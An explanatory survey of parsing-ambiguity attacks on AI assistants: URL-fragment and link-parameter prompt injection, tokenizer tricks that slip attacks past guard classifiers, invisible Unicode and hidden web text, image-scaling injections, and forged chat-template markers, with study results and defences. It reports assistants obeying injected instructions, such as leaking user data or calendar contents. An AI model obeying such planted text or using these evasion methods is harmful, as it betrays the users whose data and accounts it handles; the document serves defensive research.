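The Atlas attack needed a broken link. In other cases, part of a perfectly valid link reached an assistant as a prompt.

One attack uses the fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign. Browsers traditionally use it to jump to a place on a page, and they don't send it to the website's server. Simonovich (2025), in *HashJack*, found that three AI assistants (Perplexity's Comet browser, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome) received the whole address, including the fragment, when a user asked them about a page. If an attacker had written instructions in the fragment, the assistants could follow them, for instance by adding a false phone number to an answer about a bank.

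The user saw a genuine address and a genuine page. The server couldn't detect the attack because the fragment never reached it. In Simonovich's tests, only Comet sent a user's data to an outside address in the background. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches. In Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*, Simonovich said widespread exploitation was unlikely because the victim has to open the link and then ask the assistant a question.

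The attack didn't work on Atlas or on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. According to Simonovich, Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment. This suggests withholding the fragment from the model would be enough to stop the attack, although Claude for Chrome also differs from the other products in its model and safeguards.

Companies disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Microsoft reported a fix in October 2025, and Perplexity completed one in November. Simonovich could not reach Perplexity at first and went through Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws, which initially closed the case as not applicable. Google marked the behaviour as intended. According to Simonovich, Google regards misleading model output as social engineering (tricking a person), not as a breach of a security boundary. That argument is easier to accept for Gemini, which only showed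 text and links in these tests, than for Comet, which sent out data without the user's knowledge.

In HashJack, the browsers parsed the address without error and passed all of it to the model, as their designers had intended. The model then misread part of the address as an instruction, although the rest of the browser treated that part only as a position on a page. Atlas involved the same confusion about type and source, but in HashJack it occurred in the model, after the browser had given it text it didn't need.

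Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal, used a link that worked as designed. Many AI services let a link carry a prompt in a parameter named "q". Clicking a Copilot link with "Hello" in that parameter would have the same effect as typing "Hello" and pressing Enter. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how an attacker could use this feature to run a prompt in the victim's account after a single click. The full attack also bypassed Copilot's protections against leaking personal data, but that step was unrelated to how Copilot read the link. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the problem to Microsoft in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026.

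Copilot correctly identified the text as a prompt, because the parameter exists to carry prompts. Its only error was treating the person who clicked the link as the person who wrote the prompt. Reprompt is therefore a borderline parsing-ambiguity attack. Copilot interpreted the click differently from how the user meant it, but the designers had chosen that interpretation deliberately, and better parsing wouldn't have changed it.

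Varonis advises companies to treat prompts in links as untrusted, and users to read any prompt that appears automatically before running it. A service could allow this by filling in the prompt and waiting for the user to press Enter. That would keep most of the convenience of these links, but would protect only users who read the prompt and understood what it would do.

Microsoft's patch for Copilot Personal didn't protect its other products. In June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search that also began with a prompt in the "q" parameter. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one click could expose emails and files from a victim's work account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it too.

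## When a guard classifier and the model read different text

The browsers in those attacks passed text to a model without determining whether it was a command or who had written it. A guard classifier gives the system another chance to catch hostile text before the main model acts on it. But the guard usually has its own tokenizer and training, so it can misclassify a message that the main model interprets correctly.

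Sometimes the guard and the model don't receive the same text. An email assistant might send the guard the manager's question but not the caterer's email, or have it check a reply without the question. Without the question, a reply like "Yes, for 18 at 12:30" could be about lunch or almost anything else. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that a guard with a shorter context window than the model can also miss what is only clear from the whole text.

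A guard and the model it protects may split the same characters into different tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of DeBERTa, a small language model that developers often adapt into guards, and Llama Guard, a larger guard from Meta. In a test of 100 random token sequences, a sequence of 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens. The gap may be different for ordinary sentences.

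### Three ways to cut a word

Most tokenizers use one of three methods, which differ in how they build a vocabulary and in how they apply it to a new word.

- **Byte-pair encoding (BPE)** starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in its training text. To cut a new word, it splits the word into characters and applies the merges it has learned.
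- **WordPiece** also builds longer pieces from shorter ones, but it chooses the merges that most improve a statistical model of the text. To cut a new word, it takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest.
- **Unigram** starts with a large vocabulary and gradually discards the pieces it needs least. Each remaining piece has a probability. To cut a new word, Unigram compares the possible divisions and picks the most probable one.

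Suppose a tokenizer has to split "barstool" using a vocabulary that contains "bar", "bars", "stool" and "tool". WordPiece takes "bars" first because it is longer than "bar", which leaves "tool". Unigram multiplies the probabilities of the pieces and chooses the split with the highest product. If "bar" has a probability of 0.004 and "stool" 0.001, their product is 0.000004. If "bars" has 0.001 and "tool" 0.003, their product is 0.000003, so Unigram chooses "bar" and "stool". BPE could produce either split, depending on which merges it learned first.

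*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) shows how three tokenizers handled the word "Revoked". A BPE tokenizer split it into "Rev" and "oked", a Unigram tokenizer split it into "R" and "evoked", and a WordPiece tokenizer lowercased it and kept it whole. These differences did no harm because each classifier had been trained on text split by its own tokenizer.

A classifier can mislabel text when a familiar word is split into unfamiliar tokens. The token numbers for "bars" and "tool" don't indicate that together they spell "barstool", so a model has to learn this from examples. A small guard may have learned to recognise an attack mainly from a few words, and splitting one of them leaves it with much less evidence. *SelfGrader* (2026) calls this weakness "token segmentation bias". Splitting the word distorts the classifier's internal representation of its meaning, which makes the label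 less reliable.

Larger models handle this better, probably because they were trained on far more text, including misspellings and rare names. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were surprisingly robust to token sequences they had never seen in training. Some unusual ways of dividing the text even improved their answers on arithmetic and code. Models without instruction training also captured the meaning but could not continue the text fluently.

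This robustness has limits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, changing only how the text was split into tokens. The effect depended on the language. Tokenizers already split some languages almost into single characters, which left little room for comparison. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that breaking up a word can also weaken the main model's own refusals, so the main model does not simply process such text better than the guard does.

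### Which guards TokenBreak exposed

Schulz, Yeung and Evans, of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks (detecting prompt injection, spam and toxic language) and three tokenizer methods. For each classifier, they took 1,000 samples, counted how many it caught, and then made small changes to the text of those. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the changed text harmless.

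They also tested a defence, described below, on the six classifiers that did not use Unigram.

| Task | Tokenizer | Original samples caught | Of these, missed after the changes | Missed with the defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.20% | 2.09% | 0.00% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.80% | 11.90% | 0.17% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.60% | 0.00% | not tested |
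| Spam | BPE | 98.10% | 4.28% | 4.08% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.20% | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.80% | 0.00% | not tested |
| Toxic language | BPE | 78.40% | 25.26% | 18.88% |
| Toxic language | WordPiece | 78.50% | 76.05% | 22.93% |
| Toxic language | Unigram | 87.70% | 0.00% | not tested |

WordPiece classifiers were the most vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 55.62%. The average for BPE classifiers was about 10.5%, and no attack on a Unigram classifier succeeded. Schulz and colleagues attribute the difference to Unigram comparing different ways to divide the whole word, which tended to keep the words that mattered to the classification intact.

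The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effects of other differences between the models. The WordPiece classifiers all belonged to the BERT and DistilBERT families, the BPE classifiers to RoBERTa, and the Unigram classifiers to DeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. These families also differ in design and training. Schulz and colleagues consider the link between family and tokenizer useful because a guard's family is enough to predict its tokenizer, but it also means that the nine classifiers provide rather little evidence about tokenizers alone.

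A classifier with a zero in the table also isn't necessarily the best choice. The Unigram detector for prompt injection caught only 35.6% of the original samples. The BPE detector missed 2.09% of the samples it had caught before the changes, but it still caught about 61% of all the samples. The samples came from players' messages in a public hacking game, so some may not have been real attacks, but the gap between the two detectors is still large.

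Unigram does not protect against every attack on a tokenizer either. Schulz and colleagues cite work by Chester on a different attack that targets guards with Unigram tokenizers. They add that the main model often has trouble fully understanding the altered text, which makes the attack less useful.

### Cutting the text before the guard does

Replacing a guard's tokenizer normally means retraining the guard, because the classifier has learned what its tokens mean. Schulz and colleagues tried to get some of Unigram's benefit without retraining. Their defence splits the text with a Unigram tokenizer, then looks up each piece in the guard's vocabulary and passes on the matching token. If a piece is missing from that vocabulary, the guard's usual tokenizer splits it further.

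With the defence, the average attack success rate across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. This is better evidence about tokenization than the comparison between families, because each classifier stayed the same and only the way its input was split changed. It comes close to the repair test, but the defence only gives the guard pieces it is more likely to recognise and doesn't make its reading match the main model's.

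The defence stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against the WordPiece classifiers but hardly changed the result for the BPE spam detector. The remaining attacks may have had another cause, or the new division of the text may still have been unfamiliar to the classifier. Schulz and colleagues don't report how often the defended classifiers blocked harmless text. This is an important gap because the defence gives a classifier input that differs from its training data even when nobody is attacking.

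For a jailbreak to work, the main model also has to understand the altered text and act on it. Schulz and colleagues tested this with two prompts on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The first was a request to translate an earlier prompt into French, and Qwen made the same overly literal mistake with the original and altered versions. The second was a request for a password, and Qwen refused both versions. It evidently understood the altered request, but its refusal shows that a guard's error does not always lead to a jailbreak.

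The French example also shows that a guard and a model can interpret text differently even when they use the same tokenization method. The guard in that test used BPE, as Qwen does. But two BPE tokenizers can have different vocabularies, and even when the tokens are identical, a model trained on them in many more contexts may extract more meaning from them.

### Six detectors and two kinds of change

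Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors that developers were using. They ran 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks through them, first unchanged and then altered. Twelve of the alteration methods changed the characters in the text, sometimes using characters that a person would not see. The other eight used algorithms that mostly replaced influential words with similar ones.

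The table shows the share of attacks that each detector labelled harmless, averaged over the methods in each group and rounded to whole numbers. The figures for unchanged text are calculated from Hackett and colleagues' reported detection rates.

| Detector | Injections missed: unchanged / characters altered / words altered | Jailbreaks missed: unchanged / characters altered / words altered |
|---|---|---|
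| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% / 72% / 63% | 10% / 60% / 13% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% / 77% / 95% | 1% / 51% / 24% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% / 20% / 68% | not tested |
| Meta Prompt Guard | under 1% / 70% / 3% | 0% / 73% / 13% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% / 88% / 15% | 0% / 92% / 36% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | not tested | 13% / 73% / 65% |

In most cases, character changes reduced detection more than word changes did. Meta's detector caught nearly every unchanged injection but missed 70% after character changes, while word changes barely affected it. The two Protect AI detectors were more vulnerable to word changes.

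The alterations did not cause all of these misses. Hackett and colleagues count an altered attack as successful if the detector labels it benign, which appears to include attacks the detector had already missed unaltered. If so, character changes raised the miss rate of Protect AI v2 by only about four percentage points, and word changes raised Azure's miss rate for jailbreaks by about three. With only 78 jailbreaks, each one accounts for more than one point.

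The test also counted an attack as successful once the detector let it through, whether or not GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model behind the detector, then obeyed. Hackett and colleagues did check that altered prompts could still work, and they call for a more rigorous measurement of how much the alterations weakened them. They notified the companies between February 2024 and April 2025, so the results apply to detectors from that period.

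### A mismatch or an ordinary mistake

A guard can let an attack through because it reads the text differently from the main model. It can also misclassify text that it reads well enough. Hackett and colleagues mention both possibilities, citing differences in the tokens and input lengths that guards support and gaps in the guards' training data.

Their results help separate the two. Protect AI built both of its detectors on the same version of DeBERTa, yet the first missed 62% of the unchanged injections and the second missed 16%. Because the detectors share a base, training is a better explanation for the gap than the tokenizer. Replacing a word with a common synonym also shouldn't create strange tokens, so most of the misses after word changes were probably ordinary classification errors. The misses after character changes are harder to attribute to one cause, because an altered character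 can both produce unfamiliar tokens and make the text unlike anything in the guard's training data.

In November 2025, HiddenLayer reported a clearer case of ordinary error. Schulz and Yeung (2025) found in *EchoGram* that certain short text sequences could reverse a guard's verdict. They trace this to training data in which harmless examples and attacks often come from different collections. If a sequence is common in one collection and rare in the other, the guard can wrongly treat it as evidence that a prompt is harmless or an attack.

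If the phrase "ignore the previous" appears in a guard's training data almost only in attacks, the guard may block an email in which a caterer asks a manager to ignore the previous menu. The guard needs more training examples of harmless uses of the phrase. Giving it the main model's tokenizer would not help, because it already received every word intact.

Schulz and Yeung found both false negatives and false positives, so attackers could hide an attack or flood a security team with false alarms. The same sequences affected the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, an open guard model. A fault in the training data explains this better than a small model's lack of understanding. However, EchoGram is a company blog post with selected examples and no overall success rate, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are.

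The two causes can overlap. A guard that misclassifies broken-up words was also trained on too few of them. Its developers could repair it by changing how they split the text or by adding broken-up examples to its training data. Under the repair test, the attack counts as a mismatch if the first repair stops it, even though the second might have worked too. For EchoGram, only changes to the guard's training seem likely to remove the cause.

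### Guards with a modified tokenizer

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe Prompt Guard 2, Meta's successor to the detector that Hackett and colleagues tested. Meta hardened its tokenizer to resist broken-up words and manipulated spacing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the earlier version caught 21.2% of attacks in English text and Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. Both versions took 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens.

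The new tokenizer probably explains little of this gain. Meta also narrowed the guard's task to explicit attempts to override instructions, expanded its training data and changed its loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The guard's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, attributes the jump in recall to the new loss function.

The AUC figures in the documentation also support this. AUC measures how well a guard ranks attacks above harmless prompts, with 1 for a perfect ranking. It rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so the old guard already ranked most prompts correctly. But some harmless prompts apparently received very high scores, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also let most attacks through. The new loss function discourages the guard from becoming overconfident about the harmless examples in its training data, which, according to Meta,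 reduces false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that handle untrusted text. With Prompt Guard 2, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The recordings contained one narrow kind of injection, and the test didn't compare the old and new tokenizers in an otherwise identical guard. The attack Chester described targeted Prompt Guard 2, so the hardened tokenizer evidently did not stop every such attack.

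*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a different approach, which detects disguised text by measuring the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers are trained to represent ordinary text with fairly long pieces, so disguised text tends to produce many short ones. A filter can flag a message whose average is unusually low, and this adds little computation because the system has to tokenize the message anyway.

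Harmless text can also average few characters per token. OpenAI's sample sentence "2 + 2 = 4." has ten characters and eight tokens, an average of 1.25. Harmless messages in a language that the tokenizer splits almost into single characters could look just as suspicious. A developer would need to set different thresholds for different kinds of text, or send flagged messages for a further check instead of blocking them.

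*SelfGrader* keeps the tokenizer unchanged but changes how the guard classifies text. Many guards are language models that write out a label. SelfGrader instead uses the scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens before it chooses one. In a test that broke up words across seven benchmarks, Llama Guard became highly unstable, while SelfGrader's detection of unsafe text improved slightly on average. This suggests that some of the lost information remains inside the model even when its written label is wrong.

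### Guards that share the model's reading

A guard could avoid a separate tokenizer altogether by using the main model's own internal work. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. It computes

p = σ(W · a + b),

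where a is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe uses no tokenizer of its own, so it cannot disagree with the main model about where the words were cut.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a probe at Anthropic to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It runs while the model writes its reply. In training, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one misleading token would be less likely to block a whole conversation. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion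 for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than an extra-small separate classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. All three used thresholds that blocked 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters in a system meant to let scientists work.

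The probe is part of a larger redesign that also addressed the guard reading less than the model. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the model's replies without the user's questions, so a reply whose meaning depended on the question could look harmless. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues replaced this system with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. In their tests, the rate of serious failures fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, but the new classifier cost 50% more.

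They then reduced the computation in stages. At first, a small classifier screened every conversation and sent about 10% to a larger one. In the final version, the probe replaced the small classifier and passed on only about 5.5% of conversations. The system scored those with a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and a separate classifier's score (45%).

The final system used 3.5% as much computation as their version of the older design. In a month of trials on real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.050% of requests, while the older design flagged 0.073%. The two-stage system without a probe had flagged 0.036%, so adding the probe saved a lot of computation but apparently caused some extra refusals.

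The effect on missed attacks is less certain. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against the final system and 13 in 695,000 against the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four failures, so the difference could partly be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions and payments to testers changed. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test text that separate tokenizers split differently, so their results don't show that shared tokens caused the improvement.

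One drawback of sharing the main model's reading is that the probe inherits any misunderstanding of the message. Even so, in the tests on recorded attacks, the probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier missed the fewest attacks. A second guard is useful partly because it makes different mistakes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* extends this idea by treating disagreement between two guards as a warning sign. Attacks tuned to one guard often failed against a guard from another family, and the paper suggests, without testing it, that their different tokenizers may be the reason.

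## When people and models see different content

A person can check a model's input, much as a guard classifier does. Under the definition of a parsing-ambiguity attack, the person is then the checking component and the model is the acting one. For example, an office manager has usually glanced at a caterer's email before she asks an AI assistant to summarize it. If she sees only a menu and a delivery time, she has no reason to keep the email from the assistant. But the model reads the data behind the display, which can include text that the screen doesn't show her.

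An attacker who exploits this difference needs content that looks ordinary, which depends on who views it and with what software. The same email could look normal in a manager's mail program, have odd gaps in a colleague's text editor, and look suspicious in a program that lists every character. In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues attribute one type of attack on AI agents to the gap between human perception, machine parsing and dynamic rendering, in which a page changes as the browser displays it.

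### Characters with no visible shape

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in most of the world's writing systems, includes characters that control how text is joined or laid out. Many of these are invisible on screen, but they stay in the text when someone copies it, and a tokenizer can turn them into tokens like any other characters.

Some "invisible" characters are visible in certain programs. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. The paper rejected 105 because they showed a symbol or changed the layout, and warns that some of the other 130 may still show up in certain browsers or editors. It had a legitimate purpose, which was to audit which data someone had used to fine-tune a model.

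### Text that a page does not display

A web page comes with a lot of material that browsers don't display, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and headers sent before the page. Formatting can also hide ordinary text, for example by giving it the same colour as the background.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387, of which about 87% were invisible to people. Most of the invisible ones were in places that browsers don't display. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they could still find 2,939 of the instructions in the pages' own text, and 2,703 of those (92%) were hidden.

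Many of the instructions were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from automated reuse, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. SecurityWeek reports a similar mixture from a Google scan, which found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

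Text that people can't see may not reach a model either. About half of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers, which a model receives only if the developer passes them on. And if an agent browses alone, nobody looks at the page, so hiding an instruction may do little more than delay its discovery.

To test whether models would follow such instructions, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each in four forms. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the raw response, which includes the headers. The researchers attribute the difference to signs in the HTML that the text was hidden. Converting the page to plain text removes those signs, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. The clean-up program caused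 a similar problem when it removed the caterer's strike-through, which was part of the message's meaning.

Some of the difference comes from errors, which the model produced in 20.3% of the HTML trials, mostly because the page was too long for it. Leaving those trials out raises the HTML figure to about 1.4%, still well below the figure for plain text. The plain-text figure may also be too low, since plain text would normally omit any instruction that was in a header or comment.

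### Images that change when they shrink

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. Shrinking combines several pixels into one, so the smaller image contains only a sample of the original. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by grabbing pieces at intervals. If the pattern changes faster than you can grab pieces, the copy can look completely different from the original. An attacker can therefore make an image in which readable text appears only after shrinking.

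Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. Gemini CLI didn't show the user the smaller image that the model received. The attack also depended on a connection to outside tools that approved every action automatically. Google's Vertex AI Studio did show the user a picture, but it was the original, not the smaller version.

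These attacks succeed much more often when the image is shrunk further. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 300 images on four commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden text after shrinking but not at the original size, 512 pixels on each side. The average success rate was 58.75% when images were shrunk to 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. A system that shrinks images only slightly is therefore much less exposed to these images. The test compared a model's readings at two sizes, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that a person would have missed the text in the original.

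### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

A CAPTCHA is a test that people can pass and software is supposed to fail. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) reversed this by hiding text that a model might read but a person could not. He wrote 30 trivia questions and added an invisible instruction to each, telling the model to give a different answer. He counted a model as complying if it gave only the hidden answer.

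Graves used two encoding schemes. One relied on zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and the other on tag characters, an invisible set that Unicode originally included for marking a text's language. He combined each scheme with four levels of hint in the system prompt:

- no hint
- a statement that certain invisible characters were present and contained an instruction
- full rules for decoding them
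- full rules, with the hidden instruction reworded to tell the model to ignore all previous instructions

Each question had nine versions, including a control with no hidden text, which made 270 test cases. Graves ran them repeatedly on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 answers. The table shows how often each model complied, averaged over both schemes and all four hint levels.

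| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made such a difference because a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them. But without hints, compliance was only 0–11% with the tool and at most 1.1% without it. With both the tool and hints, compliance reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and scheme.

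The models also differed in which scheme they followed. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 complied in 69–70% of cases with zero-width characters but almost never with tag characters. Opus 4 complied in all cases with tag characters and in 48–68% with zero-width characters. Graves describes this as a difference between providers and suggests that their tokenizers or training data could explain it, though he tested neither.

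There is little evidence that each company's models share a pattern. GPT-4o-mini rarely complied, so the OpenAI result comes mostly from one model. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 complied slightly more often with zero-width characters than with tag characters when Graves pooled the results with and without the tool, the opposite of Opus 4.

### Decoding an instruction and obeying it

For a hidden instruction to work, the model has to receive the characters, work out what they spell, and then follow the instruction. A model can understand the instruction without following it.

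Graves distinguishes a model's ability to decode hidden text when told how from its tendency to follow such text without hints. His highest figures mainly measure the ability to decode. An attacker who can only write an email or a web page can't put decoding rules in the system prompt, so the low figures without hints are a better estimate of that attacker's chances. Hints also make compliance harder to interpret. A model told in its system prompt that the text contains a hidden instruction could reasonably conclude that the developer wants it to follow that instruction.

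The scoring doesn't measure decoding separately from compliance. A model that decoded the instruction but ignored it and answered the trivia question got the same score as one that never noticed the hidden characters.

The reworded instructions provide some evidence on obedience. Opus 4 complied with 32.0% of the plain instructions and 23.9% of those that told it to ignore what came before. GPT-5.2's compliance also fell, from 11.8% to 6.1%, while Sonnet 4's rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. The comparison is uneven because every reworded instruction came with full decoding rules, while the plain group appears to include trials with fewer hints or none. The extra help might account for Sonnet 4's increase, but it makes the other two models' decreases more convincing because they occurred despite that help.

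In a test of web agents by Zhao and colleagues, an agent running on Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took an action related to it in only 4.00%. An agent running on GPT-4o noticed it in 30.33% and acted in 3.67%. In the baseline runs, the agents took such actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, respectively, so the images added only five or six harmful actions in 300 cases per agent.

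A model can recognise an attack and still follow the injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues saw this in six of their 5,200 trials. For example, a model might warn the user about the page but switch to German anyway, as the page had instructed.

### Concealment from people, filters and models

"Hidden" can mean several things, which McHugh (2026) helps to separate in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* by dividing a prompt injection into seven components. Two of these are the carrier, which is the harmless-looking content that transports the instruction, and concealment, which hides or transforms the instruction itself. If a job applicant writes an instruction in white text on the white background of a CV, the CV is the carrier and the matching colour is the concealment.

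McHugh lists three targets of concealment: people, filters, and the model's own attention to safety. White text hides an instruction from a recruiter but not from a filter that receives the extracted text. A recruiter would notice a misspelled instruction, but a guard classifier might not detect it. Invisible characters can fool a person and some filters, but a simple program that counts such characters would find them.

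An attacker can also try to hide a harmful request from the model's own safety judgement by rewording it so that its aim stays the same but the harmful part is less prominent. For example, the attacker might ask a shop's AI assistant for a story in which a cashier reads out today's discount code. This isn't a parsing-ambiguity attack because, as with the customer who posed as the owner's grandmother, every component parses the message the same way.

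McHugh categorizes kinds of concealment but doesn't measure how well each one works. The categories are still useful for choosing a remedy, because showing hidden text to the user doesn't help with text that only a filter misreads.

### Removing hidden content or showing it to the user

The simplest fix for invisible characters is to delete them before the model receives the text. Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters, ideally in the tokenizer. Removing them leaves the model unchanged and brings its input closer to what the user sees, so this fix fits the repair test well.

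However, some invisible characters affect what people see. The Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* advises against using tag characters to mark languages, but notes that flag emoji still use them. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that identify the place, according to EmojiFYI's *Tag Sequence*. A filter that deleted all tag characters would turn all three into the same black flag.

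A filter could avoid this by keeping tag characters only where they form a recognised flag. Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025) defines how emoji sequences are built and supplies data for checking them, and only those three flags are in wide use. Zero-width characters are harder to filter because some emoji need them, as do some Indic scripts, where they affect how letters join. Graves therefore advises against deleting all of them and recommends that filters look for the patterns that encoding schemes produce. Such a filter would miss a new scheme with a different pattern, but a stricter one could damage ordinary messages in those scripts.

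Hidden page text has legitimate uses too. Web designers write descriptions of images for blind visitors, whose software reads them aloud. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* lists accessibility tags among the places attackers can hide instructions. A program that kept only what a sighted visitor sees would remove some hostile instructions, but also descriptions that could help a model understand the page. Searching for suspicious wording instead would produce many false alarms. When Google scanned public web pages for prompt injections, many matches were in research papers, educational posts and security articles about the subject.

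Another approach is to show the user exactly what the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that images don't need to be shrunk, and showing a preview whenever a system does transform an image. This is practical for a single picture because the user can compare the two versions at a glance. A web page is much harder to check, since its code can be too long even for some models. An interface could instead flag only the differences, for example by noting that an email contains 200 characters the screen doesn't show. That would help the manager when she is reading one email, but not when an agent opens dozens of pages while she does something else.

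Software can make some of these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that compares an image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the original. ScaleGuard reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%. When they adapted the attack to evade it, it reduced success from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests. General measures such as compressing or blurring the image barely changed the attack's success rate. ScaleGuard has to check ten versions of every image, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how much time this adds.

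Trail of Bits considers it more important to limit what hidden text can do once it reaches the model. It argues that text inside an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The manager may not be able to see an instruction hidden in the caterer's menu, but if she is asked to confirm emailing her calendar to a stranger, she can recognise that the action is unrelated to lunch.

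## Text that forges the markers between messages

An instruction hidden in the caterer's menu normally reaches the model as part of the caterer's message. Developers train models to give such text less authority than the manager's own request, so the model may ignore it. An attacker can try to avoid this by also writing the markers that separate messages. If the forgery works, the caterer's message ends early and the attacker's words follow as a new message from the manager.

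Edelman and colleagues describe a rule that should prevent this, under which only the chat template may introduce a reserved control token. But the tokenizer has to enforce the rule, and the tokenizers of popular open models don't do so by default.

### How an email can open a new message

Suppose a model's developers have chosen the characters @@OPEN@@ to mark the start of a message and reserved token 900 for them. Both are invented. An attacker who knows this sends an email with a lunch menu, followed by @@OPEN@@, the word "user" and a request to cancel Thursday's lunch. The manager asks her assistant to find the menu, and the following happens:

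1. The application fetches the email and gives it the role "tool".
2. The chat template writes its own @@OPEN@@ and the word "tool" in front of the email, then joins everything into one string.
3. The tokenizer looks for reserved markers before it splits the rest of the string into ordinary pieces. It finds the template's @@OPEN@@ and the attacker's, and turns both into token 900.
4. The model receives a message from a tool, which contains the menu, and then a message from the user, which asks it to cancel the lunch.

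Here the application checks the text and the model acts on it. The application treats the email as one message from a tool, which the rules permit. The model reads it as two messages, the second apparently from the manager, and the rules would not let an outsider send that second message. Edelman and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

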